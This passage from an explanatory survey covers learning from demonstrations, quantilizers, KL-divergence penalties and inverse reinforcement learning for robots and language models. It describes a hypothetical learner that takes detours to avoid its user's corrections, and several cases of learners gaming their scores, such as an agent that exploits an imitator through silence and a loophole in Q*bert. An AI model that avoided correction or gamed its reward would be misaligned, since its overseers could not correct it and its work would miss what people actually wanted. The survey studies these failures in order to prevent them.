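An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was but little else. To produce an "instructive" demonstration $\tau$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues maximised

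$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta \ -\ \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the demonstration's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average totals the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the human gives up to be understood. In one of the paper's examples, the instructive demonstration visited both high-reward areas, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the truth.

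An experiment compared both kinds of demonstration on 500 random rewards. The instructive ones did better on all three measures: the robot's regret, the error in the inferred weights, and the KL divergence between the behaviour that the inferred and the true rewards would produce. The differences were highly significant ($F > 962$, $p < 0.0001$ in every case), which shows that they were consistent but doesn't measure their size. The regret from instructive demonstrations was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy human, for much the same reason that a moderately noisy fox reveals the most about its rewards.

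These humans were simulated, and they knew exactly how the robot would interpret them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is much easier than in cooperative games generally, because the human's only private information is $\theta$ and the robot needs to remember only its beliefs about $\theta$. But they say that we clearly can't program a person to follow the human's policy. Kosoy similarly doubted that we could rely on signals from the demonstrator, who would have to watch the learner and adapt the signals to it. She thought this was too much to ask of a fallible human operator in charge of a powerful AI.

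### A learner that avoids correction

Both the farmer's robot and the robot in the cooperative game improve because someone shows them what they have not yet learned. A learner does not automatically have an incentive to be shown. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano considers a learner that repeatedly infers the reward that best explains the user's behaviour so far and then acts to maximise it.

His example is a robot that has to deliver a parcel. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the parcel at home and 40% to the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and to the wrong place 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot going the wrong way, they will say so, and the robot will change course.

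The best guess is "home", so the robot maximises a reward of 1 for delivering there and 0 for the office. Under that reward, avoiding the restaurant is worth 1, while passing it is worth only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect the robot to the office. The robot will therefore give up as much as 0.4 in reward on a detour to avoid the user. In fact, passing the restaurant guarantees that the parcel goes to the right place, whereas avoiding it gives only a 60% chance, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 to meet the user.

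Planning with the average reward doesn't solve the problem. Under that reward, home is worth 0.6 and the office 0.4. Avoiding the user is worth 0.6 and passing them is worth $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, so the robot will still give up to 0.08 in reward to take the detour. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the average reward is all a learner needs, but their theorem applies only once the learner has stopped learning.

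A robot that ignored what the user said would have no reason to avoid the user unless the user might switch it off, but it would keep going to the wrong place. A robot that didn't foresee its own changes of mind wouldn't avoid corrections, but it wouldn't seek them either, and in some cases it would go round in circles.

Christiano gives two remedies and thinks at least one is necessary. One is to permanently define the robot's goal as the utility indicated by all the evidence from the user's behaviour, *including evidence the robot has yet to collect*. What the user wants is then a fact the robot is unsure about, like the weather. The robot values a meeting with the user because the meeting makes it more likely to deliver to the right place. The goal in the cooperative game is fixed in this way, since $\theta$ is set before the robot acts.

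Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that even a cooperative learner would have a reason to manipulate the person into confirming whichever reward is easiest to earn. Christiano replied that a learner can't expect to gain from this if it treats the person's values as fixed in advance. An answer it knows it has forced gives it no evidence about those values, and it has no reason to try to influence the answer if it doesn't know that it can.

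Armstrong's counterexample was a learner that assumes people always act rationally. It correctly predicts that someone forced to take heroin will go on to take more, and infers that people like heroin when it is forced on them. Christiano answered that this learner predicts behaviour with one model and infers values with another, and that he knew of nobody who had proposed such a design. If the learner uses the same model for both, a false belief about people can still lead it to misread what they do, but gives it no reason to cause the misleading behaviour.

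The fixed goal is also hard to use in practice, because the robot must reason about how every future observation would bear on the user's utility, and it can't do that calculation outside simple cases. Christiano found that the remedy then raises subtle philosophical questions about how to weigh one possible utility function against another.

Christiano's other remedy is for the robot to learn the user's preferences about how it does its work. If we asked the user whether the robot should take a detour to avoid being corrected, they would say no, and the robot can predict this as easily as it can predict where they want the parcel. Christiano describes what the robot learns this way as a set of robust instructions. It isn't really part of the user's values, since nobody cares for its own sake which street a robot takes. The robot seeks information whenever the user would think that worthwhile,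 without calculating what the information is worth. He considers this remedy less principled than the fixed goal, but much easier to use in a robot with limited memory and computing time.

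## Can a policy be made more capable without inferring a reward?

Christiano's delivery robot can avoid a bad detour by predicting what its user would say about the detour. Other proposals go further by improving on what a person does, or would do, without identifying the person's reward. The learner can predict what the person would decide with much more time to think, or it can choose the better actions from those the person might take anyway.

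### Predicting a longer deliberation

A learner could predict what the town committee would have decided after another year with a good mediator, instead of inferring a utility from its poor compromise. If someone then found a cheaper way to build libraries, the learner would predict a new round of bargaining. If the members followed Nash's rule, they would agree on a park as good as before, so the park's supporter wouldn't lose out as they did when the learner maximised the inferred sum.

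*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this idea into a goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value, instead of a list of values. In Christiano's procedure, a simulated person in a virtual environment thinks for a very long time and then writes down a utility function, which the AI maximises. He didn't think this was an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precisely stated goal that wasn't obviously terrible. In a later version, people who can deliberate however they like review everything the AI saw and did, and grade it from −1 to 1. The AI tries to earn a high grade.

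The advantage is that people decide for themselves which of their choices were mistakes, but the learner has to predict the result of a process that would take far too long to run.

Kosoy doubted that training could produce such a predictor. She compared the problem to guessing whether mathematical statements are provable. A program trained on randomly generated proofs will learn to judge statements that have short proofs, but it will do very poorly on the rest. The result of a thousand years of thought is probably more like a statement with a very long proof. She also pointed out that exact predictions may be infeasible, and that it is hard to define a valid approximate one.

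Christiano agreed that no known technique could implement a goal defined so abstractly, but he thought people can do their best to pursue such a goal without knowing where it leads. Someone who wants whatever they would endorse after long reflection can still gather resources in the meantime, and an AI would mainly need to be good at more immediate tasks like this.

Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a more practical scheme, in which a program answers questions on Christiano's behalf. It asks for his help 1% of the time and otherwise predicts what he would have said. The predictor must not be able to tell in advance which questions he will help with, or it could be accurate on only those. Out of 10,000 questions, he would help with about 100, which is enough to catch frequent errors, but nobody can check a prediction about a thousand years of thought in the same way.

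Even a perfect predictor would be little use if long reflection led people astray. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suspected that human deliberation may be safe only because of the limits people face. His example was someone who wants to make themselves completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. They can't, and they eventually realise it would have been a bad idea. If a virtual environment had granted the wish, they might never have realised this.

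He also expected people with unlimited time to spend much of it deciding how to deliberate, and to adopt rules that let them change the rules. The AI would have to predict which rules they ended up with, and these might differ from person to person. Christiano replied that an AI doesn't need to share the preferences people would have after reflection, as long as it is competent and helps them stay in control. People could then deliberate in the real world while the AI kept their options open. This is much easier for the AI, but it gives up the original aim of acting on people's conclusions before anyone has reached them.

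### Wanted behaviour in one domain

In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. Such a learner doesn't need to predict what anyone would, on reflection, want for the universe as a whole. The simplest method is imitation. Learning from a supervisor's preferences between behaviours can produce better performance, because she can often recognise a good performance that she couldn't give herself.

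Most inverse reinforcement learning also belongs here. It usually needs less data than cloning and generalises a little better. A reader of the essay suggested another advantage. Suppose a cook makes soup half the time and soufflé the other half, and a robot can predict how the cook makes soup but not soufflé. A clone will attempt soufflé half the time and do something strange in those attempts. A learner that infers a reward can work out that soup is good enough and make only soup.

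Christiano used "narrow" to mean learning people's instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or remaining in control of their AI systems. He thought this could achieve a lot, because people with capable assistants could carry out far more sophisticated plans and correct errors in their own deliberation. Kosoy thought optimising people's short-term instrumental preferences was very dangerous, and compared it to giving an ape access to the controls of nuclear missiles.

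Wei Dai asked how a learner would know when an instrumental goal had stopped making sense. If it has learned that its user values dollars and the dollar then collapses, it might sell everything the user owns for dollars. He doubted that anyone could work out what different resources are worth in a new situation without a rough idea of what they are for. Shah partly agreed, and expected the learner to pick up some knowledge of people's ultimate aims, such as that they don't want to die, and to use it as a guide without turning it into a function to maximise. So even this approach needs some inference about aims, though it can be much rougher than inferring a reward.

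### Sampling from the demonstrator's better choices

A beaver builds a dam every spring, and a robot is supposed to build better ones. The robot scores each dam by the depth of the pond behind it. A dam across the whole valley floods every burrow in it, but the robot has no information about this harm, and the score leaves it out.

| Dam | How often the beaver builds it | Score | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
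| Low | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 40% | 2 | 0 |
| High | 9.9% | 3 | 0 |
| Across the whole valley | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

A robot that maximises the score will always dam the valley. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a quantilizer. It ranks the demonstrator's actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks among them at random, in proportion to how often the demonstrator takes each one. With $q = 0.1$, the robot chooses from the beaver's top 10%, so it builds a high dam 99% of the time and dams the valley 1% of the time.

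Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. An action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, an action below it gets probability zero, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between. Therefore $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action, and for any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

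The proof doesn't use any information about the cost, and it holds even if the score is worthless. If the demonstrator's expected cost is 0.001 and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a rule made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the demonstrator does, a cost on that action alone would break the bound. So any rule that satisfies the bound for all costs must keep each action's probability at or below $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps because it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

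The robot can get the same protection in practice simply by drawing 100 plans from the beaver's distribution and carrying out the one with the highest score. Each draw has only the beaver's chance of being any particular plan, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is for the beaver.

### A limit on harm is no promise of gain

The bound says nothing about whether the robot improves on the beaver.

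| Rule | Average score | Average hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beaver's own choices | 1.61 | 0.1 | 1.51 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.5$ | 2.21 | 0.2 | 2.01 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 3.07 | 1 | 2.07 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 3.70 | 10 | −6.30 |
| Maximise the score | 10 | 100 | −90 |

With $q = 0.01$, the robot stays within its bound but still does much worse than the beaver. To choose a good $q$, it needs an estimate of the beaver's hidden cost.

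Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that the score never underrates an action and that it overrates the demonstrator's actions by at most $k$ on average. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average score minus $k/q$. Under these assumptions, no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable $q$.

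The guarantee weakens quickly if the score can also omit benefits. For example, low dams might let salmon through, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ never builds one. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to $b$, the guarantee falls by a further $(1-q)b/q$. With $b = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, it falls by 4.5 to −2.43, while copying the beaver still guarantees 1.51. If hidden costs and benefits can both be any size, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

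Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a robot meant to hop forward was scored on leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The guarantee assumes the learner can sample the top fraction exactly, but these learners had to approximate it from a limited number of recordings.

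Longer tasks cause another problem. Suppose the robot builds one dam each spring for two years, and disaster follows only if both dams are in the top eighth by score. The beaver builds two such dams in one of every 64 pairs of springs. A robot that quantilizes each spring separately with $q = 1/8$ builds them every time. If it instead quantilizes both springs as a single plan, with the same $q$, it builds them at most eight times as often as the beaver.

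Making choices separately is safe if their harms add up, but Taylor gave an example where they don't. A program buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records its choices as ones and zeros. After a million minutes, the computer runs the record as software. The program never makes a choice more than twice as likely as random trading would, yet the recorded choices could be the code for a dangerous AI. Kosoy later worked out the additive case for Markov decision processes, with a hidden penalty attached to each state. She proved that a learner can compute the quantilized policy in polynomial time when it knows the environment.

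MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, mentions that quantilizers also behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. A person's everyday choices might have enormous effects that cancel out on average, and a quantilizer could multiply the harm without preserving the benefits.

A quantilizer's capability is also limited. If the demonstrator would think of a brilliant plan once in a million tries, the learner needs a $q$ of about one in a million to use it reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the demonstrator's cost. Carey therefore says in *When to use quantilization* that the method suits only tasks where doing a little better than a person is enough. He thought it was still unclear whether any important task meets this and the other conditions.

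### A penalty for leaving the demonstrator behind

Instead of capping each action's probability, a learner can subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the demonstrator. The usual choice is the KL divergence, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D).$$

Developers of language models commonly do this. They train a model to predict human text, then train it to earn a high score while penalising departures from the original model. As *GARDO* (2025) notes, the best policy has the form

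$$\pi(a) = \frac{D(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the demonstrator takes two actions equally often, the score alone decides between them, whether or not it is right.

With $\lambda = 2$, the robot dams the valley 5.9% of the time, 59 times as often as the beaver, and its average score is 2.32. A quantilizer that took the same risk would average 3.4. In this example, no value of $\lambda$ does better than the beaver once the hidden cost is counted, because the exponential gives so much weight to the valley dam's extreme score. The penalty is much easier to use on long tasks, though, because the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

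It also rules out anything the demonstrator never does, because the divergence would be infinite. Limiting the total variation distance, another common measure, doesn't do this. A limit of 10 percentage points would let the robot choose the valley dam 10.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, even if it knew the beaver's policy exactly.

### When the imitator is unsure

In practice, the penalty measures how far the learner departs from an imitator, which only estimates what the demonstrator would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty can give little protection, even if the demonstrator is perfectly safe.

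Suppose a beaver never dams the valley, and an imitator has watched it for 1,000 springs. If the imitator initially considered every damming frequency equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 1 in 1,002 to the beaver damming the valley next spring. A robot certain to dam the valley that spring has a divergence of only $\log 1002 \approx 6.9$ from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the beaver.

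The general theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Its argument goes like this:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first concrete weir in the river.
2. For every program that might describe the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until this event and then pursues a nearly optimal plan for the score.
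3. The second program is longer by some number of bits $\Delta$, which covers descriptions of the event, the score and the search for a plan. It therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
4. Both programs have predicted the record equally well, so no amount of data from before the event can change this ratio.
5. The learner can wait for the event and then follow the plan, at a total divergence of at most about $\Delta$ bits for the rest of its life.

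If $\Delta$ is small, only a tight limit on the total divergence prevents this. More training data helps only by using up simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real imitators are not ideal in this sense, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model that is weak by current standards. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as positive in tone. Mixtral played the student and served as the imitator. The agent was limited to 10 or 20 nats of divergence over the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

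With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. Agents with 10 nats did the same less completely. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

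A budget of ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the imitator would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly respond to remarks like the student's with silence even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so they advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the divergence per word. The experiment supports the claim that learners can exploit the fact that an imitator doesn't rule out simple behaviour, but it doesn't test whether nearly optimal plans are usually simple, which the theorem also requires.

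Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these models is correct, the result $\nu$ satisfies $\nu(a) \le D(a)$, and therefore

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu) \ \ge\ \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D).$$

The penalty is then at least as strong as if the learner knew the demonstrator's policy. When the models disagree, the probabilities in $\nu$ add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks for help, much as Kosoy's learner delegates to its advisor. These requests become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

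### Stronger penalties and more cautious scores

Later work has changed both the penalty and the score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that uses a chi-squared penalty on how often the policy takes each action in each state. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Making a one-in-22,000 action certain gives a penalty of 10 under KL and about 22,000 under chi-squared, so chi-squared much more strongly discourages a policy from exploiting the small probabilities an imitator assigns to actions when it is uncertain.

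Such a penalty depends on having a good policy to stay close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that if that policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the learner poor and a weak one lets it exploit the score. *MONA* (2025) adds that the right strength is hard to judge if the overseer can't detect the exploitation. In the beaver example, the robot's designer would have to know about the flooded burrows to set the penalty well.

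*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models on an ordinary score and on a cautious one, designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers. Models trained on the ordinary score did much better with a KL penalty. With the cautious score, models could move far from the original policy without the penalty and still give good answers. Distance from the demonstrator is therefore only a rough sign of harm, and penalizing it also prevents some improvements.

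How a learner reaches its policy may matter too. Some developers periodically reset the reference policy to the learner's current one. In theory, $k$ rounds with weight $\lambda$ produce the same policy as one round with weight $\lambda/k$, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{U/\lambda}$. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets gave a significantly higher true reward, which a formula for the final policy can't explain.

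### What each method has to know

Reward inference and its alternatives need different information.

| Method | What it must know about the demonstrator | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Which choices are mistakes | A way to choose among the rewards that fit |
| Predicting deliberation | What they would conclude after much more thought | Conditions under which more thought helps |
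| Narrow value learning | What they want in one domain | A way to notice when it has left that domain |
| Quantilizer | How often they take each action | A score, and an estimate of their hidden costs |
| Penalty for departures | What they might do and what they never do | A score, and the right strength of penalty |

A quantilizer or a penalised learner can use an inferred reward as its score, and the limit on its behaviour then reduces the damage if the inference is wrong. Suppose a jay buries ten acorns and digs up six, seven or eight equally often, and a robot wrongly infers that the jay hates acorns. A maximiser digs up none, and minimax regret over the possibilities that the jay likes or hates acorns leads to five. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ digs up six, because the jay never digs up fewer.

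If the robot correctly infers that the jay likes acorns, the same quantilizer digs up eight of the ten but can never dig up all of them. For the same reason, a quantilizer based on the otter can't use the net, even though the otter's choices establish that it should. Predicting deliberation doesn't have this limit, since people can approve of a tool they have never used. But there is then no record of people using the tool that could limit the harm from a wrong prediction.

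## Have learners outperformed their demonstrators in experiments?

A learner that infers a reward, unlike a quantilizer, can do better than anything its demonstrator does, if the inferred reward is still accurate for behaviour better than any the learner has seen. In 2019, researchers used the true scores in video games and simulated running to show that such learners could beat their demonstrators. Recent experiments with language models have mostly compared learners with imitators instead of with the demonstrators.

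### Learning from ranked failures

Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so a learner that watches poor demonstrations usually performs poorly too. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Suppose a jay digs up four acorns one winter, six the next and eight the winter after, and someone ranks the winters from worst to best in that order. A reward of 1 per acorn explains the ranking, and under that reward ten acorns would be better than eight.

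Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give each state $s$ a reward $\hat r(s)$. If recording $\tau_j$ ranks above recording $\tau_i$, training raises the probability that the network assigns to this order:

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}.$$

The network usually trains on thousands of pairs of short clips, which can come from only a few recordings. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well on the learned reward.

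Brown and colleagues made the demonstrations for eight Atari games by partly training a game-playing program and recording it at 12 stages. They ranked the recordings by true score but hid the on-screen score from the learner. The table gives average true scores for T-REX, GAIL and a form of behavioural cloning that doesn't need to see the demonstrator's actions.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
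|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. However, each score comes from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

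In the robot simulations, the aim was to run as far as possible. In the poorest set of demonstrations for the one-legged "Hopper", the best run covered a distance of 3.7. T-REX covered 15.1, and a program trained on the true reward covered 15.9. On the two-legged "HalfCheetah", T-REX improved on the best demonstration's 12.5 by reaching 46.9, far below the possible 199. With the better of two sets of demonstrations for the four-legged "Ant", T-REX covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. The imitation method GAIL also beat the best demonstration on Hopper, so such methods aren't always limited to the demonstrator's level.

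Brown and colleagues tested the learned rewards as well as the behaviour. In five Atari games, the total reward predicted for a recording closely tracked its true score, even when the recording was much better than any demonstration. The match was poorer in Hero, Pong and Q\*bert. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games. The Q\*bert learner scored 40 times as much as its best demonstration because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. A learner can therefore far outscore its demonstrator without a good estimate of the reward.

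### What a ranking adds

A reward of zero makes every demonstration optimal, but a single strict ranking rules it out because it rates all demonstrations equally. Rankings also tell the learner about behaviour to avoid. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, show that a reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still rate two other policies equally, even when one is far worse. A learner that knows which of the two is better can reject that reward.

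When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. If every comparison halved the remaining possibilities, seven would rule out 99% of them. Real comparisons overlap, so they rule out less. But the learner can use them to infer which features are good and which are bad, information that a designer had to supply for Syed and Schapire's guarantee.

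A ranking doesn't determine the reward beyond the best demonstration. The jay's three winters also fit a reward that is highest at eight acorns and falls at ten. T-REX works when the network extrapolates the trend correctly, which the ranking doesn't guarantee.

T-REX also needs a normative assumption, but about the ranker's judgement instead of the jay's behaviour. If someone ranked winters by the opposite of what the jay wants, the learner would infer a reward for leaving acorns in the ground.

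In the main experiments, the rankings came from the true score, which a real user wouldn't have. Brown and colleagues therefore tried other sources:

- Paid workers watched pairs of recordings and picked the better one. Their majority choices matched the true order in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.
- For the robots, the researchers ranked recordings by when the demonstrator made them, on the assumption that it improved with practice. The results were about as good as with the true ranking on most sets of demonstrations.

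They also replaced the program's demonstrations with recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in three of five games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 and the best recording scored 4,210. It did worse than the players in Ms. Pac-Man and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, both games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

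### How poor the demonstrator must be

Brown and colleagues give a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. Suppose the learner estimates the reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, and let $\epsilon(s)$ be the error in state $s$. The learner's policy $\hat\pi$ beats the average demonstration if

$$V^* - V^D \ >\ \|\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

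The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the value of the best policy $\pi^*$ minus the average value of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The first term on the right is the largest difference between the feature totals of the best policy and those of the learner's policy. The second term depends on the largest error in the estimated reward.

If the learner finds the best policy for its estimate of the reward, the difference in feature totals doesn't matter, because only errors in the estimate can cause a loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of at most 0.1 per state, the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator only if the demonstrator earns over 20 less than the best policy. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best policy earns 100, the learner is certain to beat a demonstrator that earns 75, but might not beat one that earns 90.

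This explains why poor demonstrators are easier to beat, but nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, since the Q\*bert learner beat its demonstrator without meeting it.

### Making the rankings automatically

The same paper introduces D-REX, which doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
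2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise, so that it takes a random action some fraction of the time.
3. Rank the resulting recordings by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Run T-REX on these rankings.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour and that adding more noise to the clone makes it perform worse. Brown and colleagues found that the clone's performance fell almost steadily as they added noise. Their learners had one demonstration for each robot and ten for each Atari game. The table again gives true scores from the best of three training runs.

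| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 |

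D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though in Q\*bert it used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. As with T-REX, the researchers compared the learned rewards with the true ones and found a fairly strong match in most tasks. To check whether D-REX had merely learned to stay alive, they also tested a learner that got one point for every step it survived, and it did worse than D-REX in every Atari game except Pong.

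The noise assumption works best when the demonstrator's mistakes are random. Suppose our jay always forgets the same two hiding places. Its clone never visits them, but a noisy clone sometimes does, so D-REX would count those visits as bad and learn to avoid the two acorns the jay missed.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a later method that tries to infer the skill of each demonstrator in a mixed set of recordings. It objects that noise may not make performance steadily worse in complex tasks. It also points out that T-REX and D-REX learn a reward once and then keep it fixed, so the learner may reach states where the reward is unreliable.

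### Rewards from written examples

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Developers often give a model examples of good answers and train it to predict each token from the ones before it. This method is called supervised fine-tuning, and it is the same as behavioural cloning.

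It also has cloning's weakness. During training the model always continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can therefore put the model in a situation that was rare in training, as Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it generates, but requires a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that only some tasks have answers a program can check, and people's preferences are costly to collect and often noisy. Several recent methods therefore derive a reward from the written examples.

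Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, find one in the fine-tuned model. Without discounting and with $\alpha = 1$, Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward rearranges to

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The log-probability of each token is thus a shaped version of a reward that fits the examples. But log-probabilities are never positive, so a model trained to maximise their sum learns to stop early. Li and colleagues fix this by subtracting the log-probabilities given by a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The reward is then positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning. Much like ranking a robot's recordings by date, this method assumes that later attempts are better.

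*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a contest like the one in GAIL. A critic sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, and either tries to pick the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns reward when the critic picks its answer, and both the model and the critic keep learning.

Jelassi and colleagues return to matching feature expectations, using the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model as features. A piece of text earns more reward the closer its features are to those of the expert's text. It earns less the closer they are to those of the model's other attempts, which keeps the model from writing the same thing every time.

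*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses only eight features, including length, topic and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell the examples apart from the model's answers, and its output is the reward.

The models that the researchers trained were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Main result | How the researchers judged performance |
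|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Preferred to the fine-tuned model in 55% to 67% of comparisons | GPT-4o's preferences |
| Cai and colleagues | Gains over methods without a checker: 13.7 points on a number puzzle, 8.2 on mathematics, 19.1 in win rate on poetry | Correct answers; GPT-5's preferences for poems |
| Jelassi and colleagues | More accurate than the fine-tuned model at coding and translation, and about as good as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker | Coding and translation benchmarks |
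| Wiliński and colleagues | Win rate against the original model of 85.8%, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferences |

These gains are over other methods that learned from the same examples, not over whoever wrote the examples. Cai and colleagues did compare the model's poems with the experts' own, but a gain of 19.1 points over other methods doesn't by itself mean the model wrote better poems than the experts. Where another language model was the judge, part of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward a certain style or length, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge.

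Wiliński and colleagues also tested such a reward directly, using answers from a larger model with 20 billion parameters. The reward rated an expert's answer above the model's 83% of the time for adult readers and 91% for children. But when they used it to pick the best of 16 answers from the same model, the chosen answer beat a random one only 58% of the time. Telling an expert's answers from a model's is a different task from telling a model's better answers from its worse ones.

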